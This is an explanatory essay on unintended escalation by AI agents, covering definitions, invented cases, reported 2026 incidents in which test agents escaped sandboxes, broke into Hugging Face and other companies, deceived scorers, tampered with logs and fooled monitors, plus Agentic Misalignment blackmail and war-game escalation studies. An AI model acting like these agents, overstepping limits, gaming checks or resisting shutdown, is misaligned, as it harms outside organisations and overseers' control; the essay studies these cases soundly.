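Risk amplification is a difference in risk between using a model in an agent and using it in a chat, while escalation is a change between earlier and later actions in one run. The agent that paid 1,000 wrong refunds may have amplified the model's risk, but it did not escalate. Conversely, an agent may make fewer serious mistakes than the employee it replaced and still, in one bad run, escalate far beyond what anyone wanted.

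Misuse does not count as unintended escalation, because somebody who runs the agent wants the harm. If an employee orders the refund agent to empty the shop's account, the escalation is intended, however quickly the payments grow. An essay by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) makes a similar distinction between malicious use and accidental harm. A hijacked agent is harder to classify. Suppose a customer hides instructions in a complaint and the agent follows them into making ever larger payments. The customer intended this, but he did not build the agent, set it up or run it for the shop, so the definition covers the case, although the shop would be right to treat it mainly as an attack.

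An agent can malfunction without escalating. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to build a list of 23 ways in which agents fail their users, and then questioned 73 experienced users. One of the failures these users encountered most often was an agent that used up time and computing power without making progress. This is annoying and may be expensive, but it isn't escalation, because the agent's later attempts are no more drastic than its first.

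Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe a category very close to unintended escalation, "boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. They found it in 261 of 695 reported incidents. Unintended escalation is a boundary violation that the agent builds up to over several steps. A boundary violation can also happen in a single step, as when a student asked an AI tool to make her portrait look more professional and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes.

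In computer security, "privilege escalation" means gaining more access rights than one should have. It often overlaps with unintended escalation. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent in a university lab that installed software without permission, first for one project and then for the whole machine, and then tried a command reserved for administrators. But an intruder who breaks into a network gains privileges intentionally, and an agent can escalate without gaining any. For example, the refund agent could go from answering a rude customer to complaining to his employer using only its ordinary email tool.

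Loss of control concerns whether people can still stop or correct a system. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, rates it on a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the means of control are fundamentally compromised. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates several incidents from this year at Level 2. Loss of control and escalation can occur separately, though the worst cases involve both. An agent can escalate but still stop when told to. If it ignores a stop command during a harmless task such as sorting photographs, control has failed without any escalation.

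Finally, customer-service staff "escalate" a complaint when they pass it to a manager. This meaning is almost the opposite of the one used here, because handing a problem to a person is one of the simplest ways to stop an agent from taking a stronger step of its own. An agent that hands over too few problems is more likely to take such steps.

### Four invented cases

Suppose the shop asks an agent to delete an old test copy of its order database, but the agent's first command deletes the live database, which has almost the same name. The mistake is severe, perhaps irreversible, and unintended, but it is not unintended escalation because the agent stopped after that one mistake and there was no growth.

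This conclusion differs from usage in the study of war, where bombing the wrong city is a standard example of accidental escalation. The bombing of London counted as escalation because Britain responded and the war intensified. In the database case, nothing follows the agent's mistake. If the agent noticed the mistake and overwrote the shop's backups while trying to repair the damage, the escalation would begin when it overwrote them.

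In another run, the refund tool rejects a payment of €140 because the limit is €100. The agent splits the payment into two of €70, and the tool rejects the second because the order has already had a refund. The agent then finds a manager's password in an old message, logs in and removes the limit for the whole shop. This clearly counts as unintended escalation, because each refusal led to a stronger measure and the agent's reach grew from one order to every order. The limit is good evidence that the shop didn't intend this. Using the manager's password also made it privilege escalation.

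A vague instruction makes intention harder to judge. A shop owner tells an agent to do "whatever it takes" to raise the shop's average review score by Friday. The agent asks recent customers for reviews, then offers them vouchers for five stars, and finally writes fake reviews. The agent has clearly escalated, but whether the escalation was unintended depends on what the owner meant. Most people who say "whatever it takes" mean a lot of effort within the usual limits, even though the words literally cover fraud. The fake reviews count as unintended escalation if that is what she meant, but not if she knew the agent had faked reviews last month and chose her words with that in mind.

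*We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) gives a real example of what loose goals can lead to. An AI research assistant with a strict time limit tried to rewrite the code to remove the limit instead of finishing the task. The article proposes, as a starting point, that an agent should never do anything that would be illegal for its user to do. This rule would settle the case of the fake reviews, at least where the law forbids them, without anyone having to guess what the owner wanted. Calling the result unintended does not clear the owner of blame, since she could have been more careful.

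In the last case, the shop requires the agent to ask the owner before it pays more than €100. A customer's faulty kettle has scorched her worktop. She turns down offers of €40 and then €90, and the agent pays her €180 without asking. The owner later says that she would have agreed. This is still unintended escalation, though a mild example, because the owner meant to make such decisions herself and had not approved this one.

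Because the owner set a rule, an agent's guess about her wishes is a poor substitute for her consent, even if the guess is correct. If she had set no rule and only asked for fair settlements, a correct guess would have served her well, because €180 for a scorched worktop may be just what she meant by fair. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which users often felt regret when an agent overstepped its authority, even if they rated the final result a success.

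### Is it just misaligned behaviour?

A critic could say that "misaligned behaviour", the usual term for AI behaviour that departs from what people intend or value, already covers any agent that does more than anyone meant, so a second term adds nothing. That is true in many cases. The agent that used the manager's password was misaligned by any ordinary standard, and a developer who wants to train a better model may not care whether it took one step or three to do so.

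The two ideas do not match completely, however. When the owner approves a message to "all contacts" and forgets that they include journalists, the misjudgement is hers, because the agent does exactly what she told it to. Similarly, SIPRI warns that agents with no alignment problem of their own may still behave badly when they interact.

The better reply is that escalation happens over time, so people can interrupt it. Suppose an agent takes five steps, each more drastic than the last, and an employee checks its work before each of the last four. If she has a 50% chance of spotting the trouble at each check, independent of the others, she will stop the agent before the fifth step in 94% of cases. If the agent does all its damage in one step, she has only one chance to catch it and will stop it half the time. These figures are illustrative, and an employee who misses a problem once may well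 miss it again for the same reason. Still, whether the damage builds over several steps or happens in one affects which safeguards can work, and the word "misaligned" doesn't capture that difference.

How many chances people get to stop an escalation depends on the agent's set-up as well as the model. Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can do about a failing agent depends on how much it completes between the points where someone is involved. The people who deploy the agent decide how much that is. The same model on the same task can therefore produce an escalation that someone stops early or one that nobody sees until it is over.

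People cannot always stop an agent in time or see everything it has done. One coding agent in Wang and colleagues' collection deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for a person to intervene. The users whom Mittal and colleagues questioned rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. In the university lab, a researcher noticed the problem after 12 minutes, and the agent stopped when told to. But Cuadros and Maiga report that the 107 unauthorised folders it had left behind were found only in a detailed review days later.

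## Cases of agents going further than anyone asked

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Without being asked, agents running on two of the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a long technical report and let outsiders examine the agents' records. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days studying them, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

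### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve secret text called the flag. The agents were told to use only that weakness and that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet.

The agents had far fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI left out the filters that block dangerous hacking, the standing instructions that encourage agents to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public with full safeguards.

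OpenAI's agents had been overstepping since May. Early that month, an agent in training needed files from the internet to fill in a spreadsheet. When it could not reach them, it tried and failed to break into an internal service that supplies agents with software packages. A few days later, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Others found the note and left their own, turning the service into a message board. By the end of May, agents had reached the internet through the service, and by the end of June they had administrator rights over it.

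An internal OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the agents, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

By the end of the next day, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. On 10 July, one of them found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online and posted them for the others. On 11 July, agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later they had high-level access to several of the company's computing clusters. By 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off, they had run code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and some private data, and altered a private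 repository, although the change never reached a live product. METR counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The agents' actions escalated at each stage, from a missing file to another company's servers.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Most failed, and every destructive command to the company's cloud services was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out (Fortune, 2026). The agents seem to have been somewhat careful about breaking things, but they still did damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with public models or datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, and it reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew it came from a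 test. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most of them already had the correct flag because they had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags. But they had also read the benchmark's published paper and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the flags they already had would have passed.

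OpenAI says the agents mainly wanted to cheat by looking up solutions. METR found that they mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, which fits better with their already having their flags. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contain small tests in which the agent ran one command but the log shows another. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. These percentages are approximate because the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

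Many agents recognised that they were out of bounds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. That agent paused, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it carried on as if somebody with authority had given permission. A few agents refused outright, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around that time joined in.

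### What persistence added

OpenAI concluded that persistence is valuable but "can amplify misalignment". Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to find and use the board.

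Even when each step has only a small chance of causing harm, a long chain of steps makes harm more likely. Here, the chance per step probably also rose as the chain went on, because an agent that keeps going after trying every permitted method has only forbidden ones left.

Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, OpenAI told an agent to make a post on a practice website show a particular update time. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time there. The training process scored this as a success. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

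OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In later experiments, it gave the models the instructions and scaffold that customers get, which reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both findings come from tests that OpenAI ran after it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well the same safeguards would handle a new kind of incident. The company has stopped using the research model and is training newer ones to ask for help or stop when a task is broken.

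### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth in a set of records that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of tests and training and found no other case as severe.

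In all four incidents, Claude was taking a test built by an outside company, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. As in OpenAI's tests, the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Each run involved a single agent and lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

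| Model | What held up the task | What the agent did next | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered an outsider's system, collected credentials and read one person's personal information | It ran out of budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not get the flag from the fictional target | Attacked a real company with a nearly identical name and, in the most aggressive run, downloaded user data and deleted an account | In that run, it lost access |
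| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan needed an account on a public software registry | Looked for money to pay for a phone number to register with, later published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out while it prepared another attempt |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |

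In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since it had told the models they were in a simulation, which was why they said so. By September it had changed its view, and it now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

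The Mythos 5 case changed Anthropic's view the most. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Anthropic showed each result from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly said that a result came from a real system after only 1% of its actions.

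Anthropic tested what would have stopped the models by going back to chosen points in the records, editing what the model had just read, and letting it continue many times. When Anthropic added stronger signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

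A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% when three more turns had followed it. A rule at the top of an agent's instructions may therefore not hold for a whole day's work, although Anthropic tested the effect only near harmful actions in these few runs.

In July, the internal research model looked like the good example because it had stopped by itself. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If each additional ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 more actions. If the replays that continued all did so for the same underlying reason, the model might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the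 truth.

Telling this model that it could stop made much more difference. Anthropic changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during the real incident, which is partly why Anthropic is less worried about that case.

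Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Nobody had told the model that it lacked permission, and it continued to interact with the company's site in about 69% of replays. Evidence that the business had existed for years hardly changed this, but information about permission did. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was only reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

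Newer models do better but are still unreliable. In simulated versions of these tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The simulation software tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. The newer models did serious harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

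The incidents also exposed a weakness in monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors is a language model that reads agents' records afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's stated reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

### Other breaches

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 during the institute's own hacking tests. Anthropic left that case for a later assessment but drew on it for simulated tests that also checked whether models would try to deceive people reviewing their code. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during testing. In September 2026, the Indian Express put the number at three.

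In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. According to Information Age, the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In a smaller case from May, OpenAI gave an internal model the modest task of posting some test results to a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service. Fortune (2026) reported that the model got around the restrictions of its sandbox and posted the results to GitHub, a site where developers share code. The same article mentions a case Anthropic disclosed in April, in which an early version of its Mythos model escaped a sandbox. Anthropic had told that model to try, so the escape itself was within the request.

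### Agents doing office work

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents in a setting closer to everyday use than hacking tasks. In February 2026, they set up six agents on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a computer's command line. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents, tricked them and tried to break them.

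Researchers found at least ten significant security breaches and described eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Several reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

In the first case, a researcher asked another person's agent to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and offered what it called a "nuclear" option. After asking the researcher twice to confirm, it reset its email setup, which cut off its own access to the mailbox. It had not properly checked that the secret was gone. It had also asked the wrong person for permission, because its owner had not agreed to any of this.

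The study also found that agents often held back. They rarely used the features that would have let them work unprompted, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. The researchers had also given many users access to the agents, against OpenClaw's security advice. They aimed to establish that such failures occur in a realistic setting and did not try to estimate how often agents fail.

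A better-known failure happened at Amazon in December 2025, when a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending went down for 13 hours in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had decided to delete and rebuild the environment. Amazon blamed user error rather than the AI, saying an engineer had broader access than expected, and introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. If Kiro deleted the environment without first taking a weaker step, this was a drastic mistake but not escalation.

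The most famous example is an experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic put models in charge of email at a fictional company. The agent learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

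Anthropic had deliberately built a situation with few other ways out, so the 96% blackmail rate is weak evidence of how models would behave in real offices. Its later models, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, almost never blackmail anyone in this test. They have also become better at recognising tests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. Other misconduct persists. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical.

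### How often this happens

Nobody knows how often agents escalate in ordinary work. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. These runs were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and the rate is an average over runs that went smoothly and runs that got stuck. The rate must have been higher among runs in which the task could not be completed and a real target was within reach, but Anthropic has not published how many there were. It may be far lower for an agent that pays refunds with a spending limit.

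OpenAI's case has a similar problem. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were probably a few per cent of the total. But these agents did not act independently, since one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others. Counting the 700 attackers as 700 separate failures would be as misleading as counting the whole incident as one failure.

The known cases are also unrepresentative, because companies mostly hear about the dramatic ones and researchers set out to provoke others. This makes agents look worse than they are. But incidents can also go unnoticed. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach after its first review had not noticed that anyone had broken in. Anthropic found the incidents only by searching its records, and few companies that use agents could search theirs on that scale.

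### Operational failure, misalignment or excessive literalness

Some engineers see these incidents mainly as security failures. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls that case a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would prefer to see it written up in the dry style of an air-crash report. This view has a lot of merit, because a properly sealed sandbox would have stopped all the agents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests from reaching an outside company, whatever they were inclined to do. Amazon explains the Kiro outage in a similar way.

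Others think the models took their tasks too literally. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, says that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to. This explanation fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, since its instructions named a goal and set no limits on where to look, but it fits the Hugging Face attack badly. Those agents broke an explicit rule about which method to use, which a literal-minded worker would have followed, and looked for ways to hide the violation.

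The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* therefore treats the case as a textbook example of misalignment, in which training for success produced an agent that put success ahead of doing the task as its makers intended. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that the case should make people take loss of control seriously. OpenAI also calls the behaviour misaligned, though in an "outlier scenario". Neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's describes agents with larger aims of their own, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents.

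The experiments suggest that both the set-up and the model are to blame. In Anthropic's simulated hacking tests, every model faced the same kind of broken task, but the share of runs with severe harm ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5, a difference that comes from the models. The set-up also matters, because OpenAI's models became far less likely to attack infrastructure once they had the ordinary scaffold and instructions, without any retraining. The agents could reach Hugging Face because their sandbox was poor, and they went there largely because of their training. A company that buys an agent can limit what the agent can reach, but it depends largely on the model's developer to address the training.

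## Escalation between agents and in simulated crises

Neither the company that runs an agent nor the developer of its model controls how somebody else's agent will respond. When two agents react to each other, their actions can escalate even though each does what its owner wanted at every step.

Suppose two companies each use an agent to guard a computer network. If an agent notices suspicious traffic, it probes the sender's servers to find out who is behind it. The first agent runs a routine check that sends the other company 10 probes a minute. The second agent finds this suspicious and responds with k times as many probes, the first responds with k times as many again, and so on. After n replies, the rate is 10 × k<sup>n</sup> probes a minute.

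| Response factor k | At the start | After 5 replies | After 10 replies | After 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 25 | 62 | 383 |

The exchange dies out when k is below 1 and, in theory, grows indefinitely when k is above 1. In practice, the growth stops when a server fails, a person steps in or one of the agents reaches a limit in its scaffold.

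This can happen even if neither agent is aggressive. If each tries to match what it receives but overestimates it by 20%, k is 1.2. Anyone who checked one agent's log would find a series of replies that look proportionate.

If the agents have different factors, the outcome depends on the product of the two. An agent with a factor of 1.5 is harmless when paired with one whose factor is 0.6, because each full exchange multiplies the level by 0.9. If the other agent's factor is 0.8, each exchange multiplies the level by 1.2, so it keeps growing. A company that tests its agent alone, or against one calm partner, will not see this escalation. The dependence on both agents also complicates the legal question of who is responsible for harm that several agents cause together.

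Faster replies make it harder for people to step in. With k at 1.2, the level grows tenfold within 13 replies. Two officials who exchange one letter a day have almost two weeks to notice, while the owners of agents that reply every second have 13 seconds.

### Cyber agents and the flash crash

SIPRI describes a scenario in which two states use AI agents against each other, one to attack networks and one to defend them. The attacking agent might learn that more complex and aggressive attacks get through more easily. The defending agent might learn that active defence, such as striking back at the attacker's systems, protects its network better than passive defence. Each lesson is correct for the agent's own task, but together they make each agent respond more strongly to the other. SIPRI warns of a spiral of cyberattacks with real-world consequences unless people oversee the agents and have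 procedures for managing escalation.

The scenario is hypothetical, and it needs a defender that hits back. Hugging Face, for instance, did not attack OpenAI in return.

Programs much simpler than AI agents have already contributed to escalation. SIPRI partly attributes the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market plunged for about 15 minutes, to escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell within fractions of a second. It puts the cost at about $1 trillion. Older autonomous systems followed known rules, which made each of them fairly predictable, according to SIPRI, but this did not prevent the crash. Agents built on language models are harder to predict individually, and they have more ways to respond than buying or selling.

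### Eight nations run by language models

Most experimental evidence on escalation between language models comes from war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game that later researchers have reused. A language model played the leaders of eight invented nations, each with its own history and goals, some of which conflicted. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and ran each model ten times in each scenario.

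The researchers scored each action by its severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days in any scenario. Average scores were higher at the end than at the beginning, although most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from about 10 to 26 in the scenario without an incident. Nations also kept building up their armed forces, even though they could disarm and would gain political stability by doing so. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that predicted these jumps.

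GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in the simulations, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, was pre-trained but had no safety training, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks. It once explained such an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Real products hardly ever run on models like this, so the 7% doesn't indicate how they would behave, but the contrast with GPT-4 suggests that the later training removes much of the danger.

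### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put newer models into a simulated nuclear crisis between two rival powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

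The actions came from a 30-step version of Kahn's ladder, which ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, scored at 1,000 points. The models saw descriptions of the steps but not their point values. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that moved the action up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. After one side made a nuclear-level move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

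How far a crisis escalated depended on which models played each other. In a scenario about an alliance's credibility, Claude and Gemini reached 850 points, a threat of strategic nuclear attack, in a 16-turn game. Claude and GPT-5.2 peaked at 575. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went above 125, the level of nuclear alerts and posturing, in 40 turns. Different response factors would produce this pattern, but one game per pairing is thin evidence for that explanation.

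Nine of the 21 games were open-ended, and twelve had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was so restrained without a deadline that it lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, and its median peak was 175 points. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and its median peak was 900. In one game it mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

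All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always under a deadline. Two cases were accidents involving GPT-5.2, and Gemini deliberately chose the third. A safety test that used only open-ended games would have rated GPT-5.2 the least escalatory of the three models. Claude's median peak escalation, by contrast, was around 850 with or without a deadline.

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so some of the difference may come from the stories around them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested the effect of a known end point in a much simpler game. Two agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. An agent does best if it attacks while the other does nothing, and worst if the reverse happens. Four models each played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 320 games.

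Each game could last up to ten rounds. When the agents did not know how many rounds there would be, 65% of games ended in war, compared with 100% when they knew. Game theorists would expect this, because nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Adding a third agent raised the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 81%. Much of that increase may come simply from having one more agent that could attack. If each agent independently had a 41% chance of attacking, war would break out in 65% of games with two agents and 79% of games with three. This is only a rough check, because the models differed a lot from each other. Chupilkin also found that agents in the three-agent game wrote more about their own vulnerability and the need to strike first. In the two-agent game, letting the agents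 exchange non-binding messages reduced the share of games that ended in war to 42.5%.

Almost all the wars in the basic game began in the first round, before either agent had anything to respond to. They show that an agent can attack because it expects an attack. They provide little evidence about a different problem, spirals in which each response is more aggressive than the last.

### The same model with and without an opponent

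*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models without an opponent. The models were asked multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and gave about 380,000 answers in total. In the questions about crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they chose threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

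GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's, where it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. Some of that gap comes from the number of decisions, since Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average and a 2% chance per turn adds up to about 28% over 16 turns. Other differences must explain the rest, perhaps the opponent's moves, the rules for winning or the severity of the crises. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which matters most, but a model's answers to single questions are a poor guide to what it will do in a long contest.

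### Instructions that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), two researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reran the game by Rivera and colleagues to test whether ordinary users could reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, they used one small model, Mistral 7B, which had little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Telling the model to write down some thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57% and ended the use of nuclear weapons. Lowering the setting for randomness in the model's output cut the score by 48%. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

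Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a careless set-up causes some of the escalation. But scores still rose during the 14 days in every version, and the study did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. All eight nations also received the same instruction, which is like lowering both companies' response factors at once in the network example. A real rival may not cooperate. GPT-5.2's record in Payne's open-ended games shows what can happen to a restrained player whose opponents are not restrained.

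Instructions can raise or lower escalation. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play 3,604 games about American pressure on Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt treated a US takeover as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back near its usual level, at least in the English-language games.

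### Four objections to the war games

Many of these games reward escalation. In Payne's game, the side that escalates more gains territory. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate, and designed the game so that a nuclear strike guaranteed victory.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that such rules explain most of the escalation. In their simulations, AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and avoided war in two versions of a crisis. In a third version, one country had the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot rule out that models instead escalate because they learn from texts with far more about threats and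 deterrence than about backing down.

If they are right, the games are better evidence of what a model does when escalation looks like the way to succeed than of how it generally behaves. That is still useful, because people also give real agents goals and deadlines.

A second objection is that models can tell they are in a game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The game format can therefore remove a safeguard that would work in a plain conversation. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. The agents escalated anyway, although they may have guessed that the scenario was simulated. But a model can also mistake reality for a game, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published malicious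 software on the real internet, so good behaviour that depends on recognising real stakes is not very reassuring.

Human players escalate as well. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis simulations, three of which had two rounds. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The students escalated moderately, more than some models and less than others. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round decisions.

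Rivera and colleagues, however, cite earlier war games in which people were more cautious than the models, and Payne cites a simulated crisis between the US and China in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Students in a classroom are also a weak stand-in for officials, who would face the consequences of their decisions. The evidence so far does not settle whether replacing a person with a model makes a given crisis more dangerous, but it does show that a model that agrees with people at the start of a crisis may not agree with them later.

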